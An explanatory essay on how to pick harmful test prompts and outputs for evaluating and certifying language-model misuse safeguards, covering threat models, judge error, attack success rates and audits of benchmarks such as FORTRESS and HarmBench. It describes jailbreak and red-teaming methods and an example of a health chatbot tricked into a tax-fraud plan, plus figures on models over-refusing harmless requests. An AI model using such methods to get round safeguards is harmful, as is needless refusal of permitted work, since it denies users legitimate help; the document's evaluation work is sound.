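# Choosing harmful examples to test and certify misuse safeguards in language models

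## What safeguard tests measure and why the choice of examples matters

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from getting harmful help out of a language model. Some safeguards are part of the model, as when its developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others operate around the model, such as filters that scan what a user types or what the model writes back, checks on who may open an account, and monitoring of accounts for signs of abuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading developers' models, describes three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards block harmful behaviour when someone trying to misuse the model already has access. Access safeguards keep such people off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working over time.

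The same model can be released with or without safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards against high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 was released without the relevant safeguards to a small number of trusted partners. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse, stop Fable 5 from responding and hand the request to a different model.

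It is harder to show that such measures work than that they exist. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge their effectiveness. It adds that current evaluations concentrate on the model's own safeguards and do not address access controls or monitoring after release. The usual evidence therefore comes from sending the model harmful requests and counting how many get past the safeguards. No tester can try every harmful request, so the count depends on which ones they pick.

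### Requests, outputs and judges

A test item can be a harmful request or a harmful output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses 313 requests from a public set called StrongREJECT, including one for a deceptive email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. In a test built on requests, the tester sends each one to the model, and someone then has to decide whether the reply amounts to harmful help. A test built on outputs measures how probable the model makes a text it should never produce. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, but nobody has to grade replies, because whoever put the text in the set has already decided that it is harmful.

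For requests, the grader is the judge, which may be a person but in large studies is usually another model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six widely used judges of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, on two human-labelled datasets. The six judges use different definitions of success, so the same attack can look stronger or weaker depending on which judge is used.

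Agreeing on a definition does not remove the problem, since judges also make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. Let α be the true share of requests that draw harmful help. If the judge recognises a fraction TPR of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless ones, the score it reports is, on average,

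TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both give harmful help half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge flags 60% of the first system's replies as harmful, for a score of 0.60, but the second system scores only 0.46. The gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. It catches 90% of the first system's harmful replies and falsely flags 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second.

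The score is usually called the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts harmful goals achieved, not attacks that worked. The score therefore depends heavily on how many attempts each goal gets. They examine a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and a rival 0.31 against the same model. The first method had 392 attempts at each goal and the rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. They also retested 160 plain requests, with no attack applied, that had succeeded 31% of the time on one model when the original researchers sampled a single reply. Sampling fifty replies per request, at a setting that makes the model's wording more random, raised the figure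 to 83%, though with a slightly different judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also studies how choices about attempts and aggregation change the conclusions people draw from a single benchmark.

A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing every request, so developers tend to report refusals of innocent requests alongside that rate, as Anthropic did in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5.

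### A health chatbot and a tax fraud

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a health service that runs a public chatbot for everyday medical questions. Someone asks the chatbot for help committing tax fraud, and it declines. The same person then alters the request to get round the safeguards, and the chatbot supplies a five-point plan.

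The target domain is the set of things the chatbot is supposed to talk about, here health. The forbidden set contains all the outputs the deployer wants to prevent, such as a recipe for tax fraud. Some outputs are in neither set, and nobody needs to guard against them. For example, if the chatbot writes "The sky is blue" three times, the output is off topic but harmless.

For doubtful cases, Emde and colleagues suggest that the deployer consider whether an adversary would want the output and whether it could hurt users, the deployer or anyone else. A love poem harms no reader, but a deployer may reasonably forbid a health chatbot from writing one, because thousands of people using the chatbot as a free poetry service would cost the deployer money. The forbidden set therefore depends on the deployer's decisions and includes more than harmful outputs.

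No one can list the whole set, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. For tax fraud alone, it would include every scheme in every wording and language. There is also no precise description that would settle whether each text belongs. Emde and colleagues use a finite dataset to represent the whole set, as is normal in machine learning.

The medical experiment shows how much depends on the choice of stand-in. The stand-in was a public collection of questions and answers on general subjects, with the medical categories removed. It is a sensible sample of a health chatbot straying into topics like geography, but it may not represent advice on tax fraud well, and a larger sample of the same kind would not help.

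### What "representative" has to mean

What counts as a representative sample of harmful examples depends on what the safeguard test is for. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, show that "representative" has no single meaning. It can mean typical, proportionate to the population, or inclusive of everything in it. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) cites a 1979 survey of the word's usages by the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, which also lists its use merely to endorse the data.

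If the health service wants to know how often its safeguards will fail in ordinary use, it needs a sample of its real traffic in which tax fraud is as rare as it is among users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew conversations uniformly from past ChatGPT traffic, about 1.3 million across four releases, cut each one off after a user's message, and had another model write the next reply. Graders then counted misbehaviour, including both disallowed content and faults such as deceiving the user.

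Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests chosen because they had previously caused trouble, were correct 54% of the time, which is close to chance. However, one of the simulation's forecasts was 21 times too low, and across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4 it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. The large gap between the simulation and the hard prompts still makes sense, because choosing prompts for difficulty discards information about how common each request is.

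Even a test set that perfectly represents real use has to be large. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) stresses that a small sample with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n independent tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes roughly 300,000 tests without a failure. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a real counterpart to the health chatbot, a Portuguese public-service assistant. Testers had to question it by hand, so they cut their set of questions it should not answer to 61. Zero failures on those 61 questions would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%, and even that assumes the questions resembled what people would send.

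Even a very low rate of harmful replies matters at scale. Angell and colleagues note that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, produce one harmful reply a day on average. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a test set can miss what happens after release because users may send different requests from the testers or may send far more of them.

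A tester looking for the worst failure instead wants a varied and difficult set of examples, and how often each kind occurs in use hardly matters. If one disguised request for a tax-fraud plan works, the deployer has learned something, even if the disguise is unusual. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this sort of red teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to draw out unwanted behaviour, as an "existence proof" that need not measure anything. In this kind of testing, a representative set is one that covers the range of harmful requests. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), for instance, used clustering, which groups similar texts together, to select what it calls a representative subset of harmful prompts. This method aims to include different kinds of prompts, not to match how often people send each kind.

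Testers need to repeat requests as well as try many different ones. When Angell and colleagues took one reply per request, the model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. After 10,000 replies per request, it had done so at least once on 74% of them. A tester with a fixed budget must therefore choose between new requests and more attempts at old ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) argues that a tester looking for failures should make this choice differently from one estimating average performance, by returning to requests that passed a first, shallow check but may still fail, rather than picking the tests that measure the average most efficiently.

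The remaining aim is certification. A certificate is a proved upper bound on the probability of stated outputs, and in the approach of Emde and colleagues it holds whatever the user types. The test set consists of outputs, so the mix of user requests does not affect the result. The bound for the whole set is the largest of the bounds for its members. For the health chatbot, a thousand paragraphs about rivers and capitals cannot replace one fluent tax-fraud plan with a higher bound than any of them. A representative sample for this purpose would contain something close to the worst text in the forbidden set, which is hard to check without knowing what the worst text is.

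People mix these meanings. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explained that its standard set of disallowed requests was no longer informative because recent models handled it almost perfectly. The replacement was both more challenging and "representative of production data". Both can be true if real conversations are harder than the old test items. But if someone picked the conversations for their difficulty, the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the failure rate in actual use.

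A legitimate way to combine the two is to give some items a much better chance of selection than others, provided the sampler knows the chances and corrects for them afterwards. Chasalow and Levy trace this idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. Angell and colleagues apply a related idea to replies. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each reply by how probable it is under the original model, and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An expert who writes harmful requests from imagination has no such probabilities to correct with, so the resulting list may be excellent for finding failures but can't be weighted to estimate a failure rate.

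### Two meanings of "out-of-domain"

The health chatbot's tax-fraud plan is out-of-domain in that it falls outside the deployer's subject. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem across 21 single-purpose assistants. It samples exam questions from many fields, since there are too many off-topic questions to test them all. The open-weight models tested failed to decline 12.24% of these questions on average, and 70.72% after the questions were automatically reworded to look relevant to the assistant's job.

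Most of those questions are harmless. Lei and colleagues still treat an answer to one as a warning about the safeguards in general, because they think an assistant that breaks a simple rule cannot be trusted with a complicated one. This inference seems hasty, because developers train models to refuse help with crime separately from any instruction to stick to health. A chatbot that solves an algebra problem may still refuse to help with the tax fraud. The Portuguese test has the opposite problem. Its questions were both off-topic and unacceptable in themselves, so a refusal does not show which rule caused it.

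The term "out-of-domain" can also describe misuse that no example in the test set represents, which is more clearly called uncovered misuse. Such misuse can be on-topic. For example, someone might ask the health chatbot how to feign symptoms so that a doctor prescribes opioids, and a safeguard that only keeps the chatbot to medicine would let the request through. Emde and colleagues define the forbidden set as lying wholly outside the target domain, so a deployer who counts all medical talk as on-topic has excluded this case from the certificate before testing begins. A good test can expose off-topic answers, which are a fault in the system, but uncovered misuse is a fault in the test itself and doesn't show up in the score.

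### The order of work

Testers try to close that gap in stages. They begin with a threat model, which states who might misuse the system, for what ends, with what access and resources, and what would count as success. (Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this with a probability distribution over harmful goals.) Someone then uses the threat model to write the base set, the first collection of harmful requests or outputs. For the health chatbot, tax fraud would be one entry among many. Red teaming then looks for failures the writers did not foresee. Paraphrase expansion automatically rewords each example many times while keeping its intent, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. Finally, the tester computes an attack success rate over the enlarged set of requests, or a certificate over a set of outputs. The set can grow a thousandfold in this process without gaining any new kind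 of misuse. For example, ten thousand paraphrases of the tax-fraud request still leave out the patient with the invented symptoms.

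## Using a threat model to build the first set of examples

A developer can start its threat model from its usage policy. The AI Security Institute suggests rewriting each prohibition in the policy as a requirement on the safeguards, so that a ban on using the model for cyber attacks becomes a requirement to stop people from doing so. This shifts responsibility from the user to the developer, who has to fix the safeguards when someone gets past them. The institute also recommends naming the people the safeguards have to stop and stating any assumptions the developer is making about them.

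This is the first of five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. In the second, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. In the third, it gathers evidence that they work, which can come from red teaming, existing datasets or automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check this evidence. In the fourth, the developer plans how to repeat the assessment after release, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. In the fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example of this kind of argument. Test examples are first used in the third step, but the wording of the requirements has already determined which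 examples would count as evidence.

### Actors, aims and access

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards agency, attributes misuse risk partly to the motives, resources and constraints of the people who might misuse a model. These details affect which examples a tester should write. Anthropic added safeguards when it could no longer rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A clear explanation of a routine laboratory step could help such a person but would teach an experienced weapons chemist nothing. A test aimed at experts would therefore need harder requests and would count fewer replies as failures.

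In the chatbot example, the health service might first consider a member of the public with no technical training who wants money and can use the chat page as often as they like. The writers can then list categories of harm that serve that aim, such as tax fraud, benefit fraud and forged sick notes, and, for each category, write requests that this person might type. The requests have to fit the person's access, so if the page accepts only typed text, the writers can leave out items that depend on uploading a file or retraining the model. The writers also decide which replies will count as harmful help before they test anything. They would count a plan that the person could follow, but not a warning about the penalties for fraud.

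Writers can turn categories into requests more systematically. *SciHazard* (2026), a test set for scientific misuse, pairs hazardous entities with the stages of misuse across 12 disciplines. Pairs like these form a grid, so writers can find missing examples by looking for empty cells.

### Deciding what belongs in the forbidden set

If a test is built on outputs, its writers can ask two questions from Emde and colleagues about each text, whether an adversary would want it and whether it could hurt anyone. If both answers are no, as with "The sky is blue", the deployer can leave the text out of the forbidden set. If either answer is yes, the deployer may decide to guard against it.

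For tax fraud instructions, the answer to both questions is yes, since criminals would want them and they would harm society and the workings of government. The love poem is harder to judge because the only harm is the cost of computing. One poem costs almost nothing, so the answer depends on how much traffic the deployer expects and can afford. A small clinic might allow the poems, while a national health service might forbid them.

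The answers also depend on whose motives the deployer has considered. Emde and colleagues mention a meal-planning tool that gave toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. A deployer who pictured only criminals might see no motive for doing this, since a poisoner has easier ways to find a toxic recipe. But someone who wanted to embarrass the company would have a motive, and the recipe could hurt a customer who followed it. Emde and colleagues offer the questions as practical aids, not universal rules.

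### What a score estimates

Suppose the health service writes 200 harmful requests and the chatbot gives harmful help with 12 of them. The 6% rate describes only those 200 requests, but the service wants to draw a broader conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of people on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Before concluding that the new treatment is better, researchers have to specify which patients they mean and what counts as better. They would also reject a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other.

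For misuse tests, Chouldechova and colleagues set out the missing information in a probabilistic threat model with three parts, written (s, D, C). The success criterion s takes a reply together with the request behind it, and gives 1 if the reply is harmful help and 0 if it isn't. D is a probability distribution over harmful goals. For the chatbot, it would give the chance that a misuser wants a tax-fraud plan and the chance that they want a forged sick note. C covers the conditions, including what attackers know, what resources they have and what constraints they work under. When each goal gets a single reply, the quantity that the tester wants is

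α = P[s(reply, request) = 1], with the request drawn from D and the attack made under C.

The actual test replaces s with a judge and D with a finite set of requests. The tester can assess how good these substitutes are only after writing down what they replace.

If any of the three parts is missing, α has no definite value. Without s, one grader may count a general outline of a tax scheme as harmful help while another requires usable figures, and neither is wrong. Without D, the service could get almost any rate by changing the mix of easy and hard requests. Without C, nobody knows whether the 6% describes a casual user's only try or a determined attacker's best result from a thousand tries.

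A precise definition of an undesirable reply can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a criterion that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. Graders would agree perfectly but learn nothing about safety. The test requests can also be poorly chosen. When they reviewed 160 published "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found many that did not violate any reasonable reading of a usage policy.

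### Weighting by frequency and severity

Averaging over all test items gives each item the same weight, so D becomes whatever mixture the writers happened to produce. An invented example shows how much the weighting matters. Three categories make up 90%, 9% and 1% of all misuse, and the safeguards fail against them 1%, 5% and 40% of the time. Severity is measured relative to the most common category, where one failure does one unit of harm.

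| Category | Share of misuse | Failure rate | Share × failure rate | Severity | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 1% | 0.90% | 1 | 0.009 |
| Less common | 9% | 5% | 0.45% | 10 | 0.045 |
| Rare | 1% | 40% | 0.40% | 1,000 | 4.000 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.75% | | 4.054 |

A test with equal numbers of requests from each category would give the plain average of the three failure rates, 15.3%. The share of real misuse attempts that succeed is 1.75%, almost nine times lower. Neither figure accounts for how bad the failures are. When failures are weighted by severity, the rarest category makes up nearly 99% of the expected harm.

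A developer that tracked only the frequency-weighted rate would work on the wrong category. Halving the failure rate in the common category would cut the frequency-weighted rate by about a quarter but expected harm by only about 0.1%. Halving it in the rare category would cut the frequency-weighted rate by just 11% but expected harm by almost half.

Drawing test requests in proportion to real misuse could also leave too few examples from the rare category that matters most. Out of 1,000 requests, about 10 would come from that category. Four failures out of 10 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. If a third of the requests came from that category, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. It is better to test every category heavily enough to measure its failure rate, and apply the weights afterwards.

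Organisations consider severity when they choose what to test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute focuses on chemical, biological and cyber misuse because of how much harm could follow, and Anthropic made biological weapons a major early focus for a similar reason. Scores reflect severity much less often. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are published test sets with a fixed way of scoring, and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

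This is partly excusable because severity numbers are mostly guesses and the result depends heavily on them. If the rare category in the table had a severity of 10 instead of 1,000, its share of the expected harm would fall from 99% to 43%. Publishing a separate failure rate for each category at least lets readers apply their own weights.

Frequencies are easier to estimate. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, and these made up 0.05% of a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the product is about one in 100,000. (Two of the four published results match their inputs only if the frequencies for violence and sexual content are swapped, but this doesn't affect the method.) The approach is least useful for rare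 catastrophes. If a sample of traffic contains no requests about biological weapons, the product is zero however badly the safeguards would handle one.

### FORTRESS

Scale AI has published three expert-built test sets that show how this work is done. The company sells red teaming to AI laboratories, businesses and governments, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models need more red teaming.

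Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) chose three domains for *FORTRESS*: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. They divided these into ten subdomains, guided by American statutes and international agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They used the laws to help choose subjects, and don't suggest that a model's reply breaks one.

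Experienced red teamers tried requests on several leading models and then wrote the final prompts as single messages. An independent expert reviewed each one. Knight and colleagues report that the full set has 1,010 prompts, of which they released 500. A set built from prompts that worked against one model is unfair to that model, so they divided the prompts among developers, allotting about a fifth each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a fifth to all others. Every harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. One pair concerns the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston, and the harmless version asks for an account of the event.

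The experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt as its success criteria, such as whether the reply names specific chemical ingredients for explosives. The questions test for help beyond what a person could easily get elsewhere. Three judge models answer each question, the majority decides, and the share of yes answers becomes the reply's score. This procedure agreed with human graders about 89% of the time.

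Knight and colleagues tested 26 models released between May 2024 and April 2025. Average risk scores ranged from 14 out of 100 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 21.8% of the harmless twins, more than any other model, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 0.6%. They calculated a score of 89 for an attacker who could take each request to whichever model handled it worst. That score is more relevant if the threat model assumes the attacker can open several accounts, but a single developer can do little to lower it.

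A score of 14 could mean complete help with one prompt in seven or a little help with every prompt, which are very different failures. The overall average gives weapons and explosives 36% of the weight, because they account for 180 of the 500 public prompts. Knight and colleagues describe the risks they cover as high in impact and low in likelihood, so the mix of prompts reflects concern about severity and can't be used to estimate how often misuse succeeds. Some subdomains have very few prompts. The public set has nine on illegal weapons, and OpenAI's o3 scored 3.57 on them, which amounts to about two yes answers across all nine.

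Newer models do well on similar tests, although the scales differ. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from the testing company Gray Swan, reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon.

### Requests with both good and bad uses

Knight and colleagues left cyber attacks out of FORTRESS. They give two kinds of reason for their exclusions: an objective threshold for risk is hard to set, and harmful uses are hard to separate from legitimate ones. The second is the dual-use problem, where the same knowledge can serve good or bad purposes and the request may look the same either way.

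Scale later built a cyber set anyway. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds the points where a network is open to connections. The same scanner can help a security team close those points or a criminal break in through them. Most people who ask an AI model for this sort of help are developers, students and defenders.

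They score the request and the reply separately. Graders first judge what the user asked for from the prompt alone, because seeing a dangerous reply makes an innocent prompt look malicious and a harmless reply does the opposite. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, whereas someone who gets working code only has to point it at a target. The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. Providing a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. This fits the formal definition by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which s depends on the request as well as the reply.

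The set has 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale ran them against six models in September 2026. A judge model recorded a violation when a reply both served an attack and was specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate, 44%, came from a model with downloadable weights. Every closed model from a leading developer was under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

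Oathout and colleagues argue from these figures that a closed model protects no one by refusing to explain a port scanner, since the attacker will use a more permissive model instead. That seems right for portscanners but less convincing for harder tasks, because a count of violations doesn't show that the permissive model's help was as good as a stronger model's would have been.

They also treat cybersecurity as a special case because, they argue, in most other areas the people who ask for dangerous detail mostly shouldn't have it. Scale's own work on chemistry is hard to reconcile with this. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions that chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote so that each could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. The AI centre at NIST and other American government specialists advised on the scope and categories.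 The questions contain no explicit harmful request and no attempt to trick the model.

Scale tested more than 30 models on the questions. The average model answered about half correctly and the best about 67%. With a model's help, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry improved from about 32% to about 48%. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway, and Sehwag reports only a weak connection between identifying the risk and refusing. The models' ratings of how serious each case was also agreed poorly with the experts'.

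*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a 2026 study, found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

Many of these answers may be what the developer wanted rather than safeguard failures. DualChem's accuracy figures measure how much help a model can give, not whether it should have refused, which depends on who is asking. Refusing everything isn't a solution either. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including harmless chemistry, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

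Writers can partly solve this problem by putting the context into the request. FORTRESS does this with its harmless twins, and Oathout and colleagues write one topic four ways to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This works when users reveal something about their purpose. When a careful criminal and a chemistry student type the same sentence, no criterion based only on the text can separate them, so the developer has to check who holds the account or review its other requests.

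### What the writers did not imagine

A base set contains only the examples its writers thought of, and people who misuse the model may think differently. NIST gives several reasons for this concern. Developers can't easily foresee the uses of a general-purpose model, because others build it into products they never considered. Testers may lack a real attacker's time, equipment or niche expertise, and imitating an attacker faithfully can be dangerous or unethical. Information about some threats, such as biological weapons, is closely guarded. Knight and colleagues admit that their red teamers lack the deep specialist knowledge of malicious actors.

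Most existing benchmarks test for known risks with examples fixed in advance. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 benchmarks by whether people were aware of the risk and understood it, and placed 170 of them (81%) in this group. Another 33 were designed to find new instances of known risks, and only two to find risks that nobody had foreseen.

People usually defend threat models by saying that writing one down makes its omissions visible, so that others can object. Knight and colleagues, for example, state that the FORTRESS categories leave out cyber attacks and explain why. *SciHazard* could criticise earlier scientific test sets for concentrating on a few traditional fields because those sets had stated their fields. When NIST asked for comments on the first draft of its guidance, CDT (2024), an American digital-rights group, warned that excluding certain kinds of misuse would suggest to developers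 that they should care less about harm to marginalised groups. It also asked that developers consult social scientists, public health experts and advocacy groups as well as technical specialists.

The defence only partly works. It assumes that writers state what they left out, and Yu and colleagues found such statements for only 34% of the benchmarks. It also works much better for some gaps than for others. A grid of hazards and stages of misuse makes an empty cell easy to see, but a hazard that nobody listed has no row in the grid, so someone with different knowledge has to supply it. A tax inspector could read the health service's whole list of frauds and find nothing wrong, while a family doctor would probably soon notice that it omits patients who invent symptoms to get opioids.

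Testers can get that kind of review without publishing their prompts. The doctor needs to see only the actors, the categories and the exclusions to notice what is missing. Testers have a reason to keep the prompts themselves private. Gray Swan doesn't publish its test items because they might end up in developers' training data, and a model trained on them can pass without being any safer.

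## Audits of the harmful-prompt sets now in use

Many harmful-prompt sets are public, so outside researchers can check them. They look mainly for two properties, both borrowed from the study of school and psychological tests. A set has content validity if its items belong to the subject of the test. For example, a question about how to choose an accountant doesn't belong in a test of help with tax fraud. A score has construct validity if it tracks one real property of the model. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. The model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to choose which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled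 their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

### Harmful prompts that break no rule

The set of 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed has poor content validity. Chu and colleagues took 16 kinds of prohibited use from the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and wrote ten prompts for each. Without an attack, 31% of the prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% against Vicuna 7B, both now old models. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was 80% to 94%.

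The companies' policies don't forbid answering some of these prompts, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps and another asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. This suggests that rates this high result from the choice of prompts rather than from very unsafe models.

The political prompts had a similar problem. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts with OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. A model could therefore refuse the only clear violation, answer everything else and still have an attack success rate of 90%. Training the model to lower that rate would mostly teach it to refuse questions it may be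 allowed to answer.

### AdvBench, HarmBench and the sets that reuse them

Two older sets supplied many of the prompts that researchers still use. Andy Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), it has 500 harmful outputs and 500 harmful instructions, on subjects such as threats, misinformation and cybercrime. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 520 instructions instead. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench in 2024. It sorts its requests into seven categories by subject and four by form, and 400 of the requests use text alone.

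Later sets reuse some of these items. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful behaviours, of which 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related contest. AdvBench-M pairs AdvBench's behaviours with images. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) included HarmBench as one of five sets in a public ranking of models. Agreement between sets is therefore less impressive than it looks. If a model does well on both AdvBench and JailbreakBench, part of the second result repeats the first, and a developer who has trained a model on AdvBench's prompts has also trained it on nearly a fifth of JailbreakBench.

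There is less direct evidence about near-duplicates within a set. JailbreakBench ensures that each of its behaviours is unique, "in contrast to several existing datasets", but it does not count the duplicates in those datasets. Researchers have instead measured statistical redundancy, meaning that many items give the same information about which models are safer.

They measure it with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each language model as a student and each prompt as an exam question. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used it on the answers of up to 192 models to eight test sets. In their version, the probability that a model passes an item is

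P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An item's information about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. An item that the model passes 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much information as an equally sharp item that it passes half the time.

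Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each item according to the model's earlier answers, and on several sets they could recover the full-set score from about ten items. This reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) used six sets. It reports a similar reduction, roughly a hundredfold, on the sets whose items differed widely in how well they separated models, and smaller reductions on the others.

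Prompts can be redundant in this sense even if their wording and subjects differ. A request for malware and a request for a forged prescription are redundant if the same models refuse both. Ten items may be enough to predict a model's total score, but the developer can't learn from them which of the other several hundred requests get through, so someone looking for failures still has reason to send them all.

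### One score for several properties

The largest problem auditors found in HarmBench is that its single score mixes different behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether any score in HELM Safety measured only a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five sets looked suitable, but on three of them almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, separated the models well enough to study.

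One study analysed 81 language models' results on 398 HarmBench items and found that a single tendency to refuse didn't explain them. A statistical model that gave each language model one ability predicted unseen answers much worse than one that gave it three separate abilities, for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.322 for the best single-ability model and 0.258 for the three-ability model. A model with seven abilities, one for each subject, did about as well as the three-ability model, so the data don't show how many abilities there are.

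Copyright stood apart most clearly, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model can therefore pass these items simply because it doesn't know the text. Even after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted answers slightly better than a single ability did.

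Mixing different kinds of request in one prompt set affects comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two companies' models still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, the models differed on only one. Some of the apparent difference between the companies may therefore come from combining these kinds of request into a single measure, although the matching could also have hidden real differences.

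The mixture matters more because the categories differ widely in size. Copyright has 100 of the 398 items, chemical and biological harm has 56, and harassment has 25. Suppose one model reproduces every copyrighted text but refuses everything else, and another helps with every chemical and biological request but nothing else. The first passes 75% of the items and the second passes 86%, so the second looks safer, though few people would agree that it is.

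A single category can cover different behaviours. Yu and colleagues describe earlier work in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an operation and playing a part in a story.

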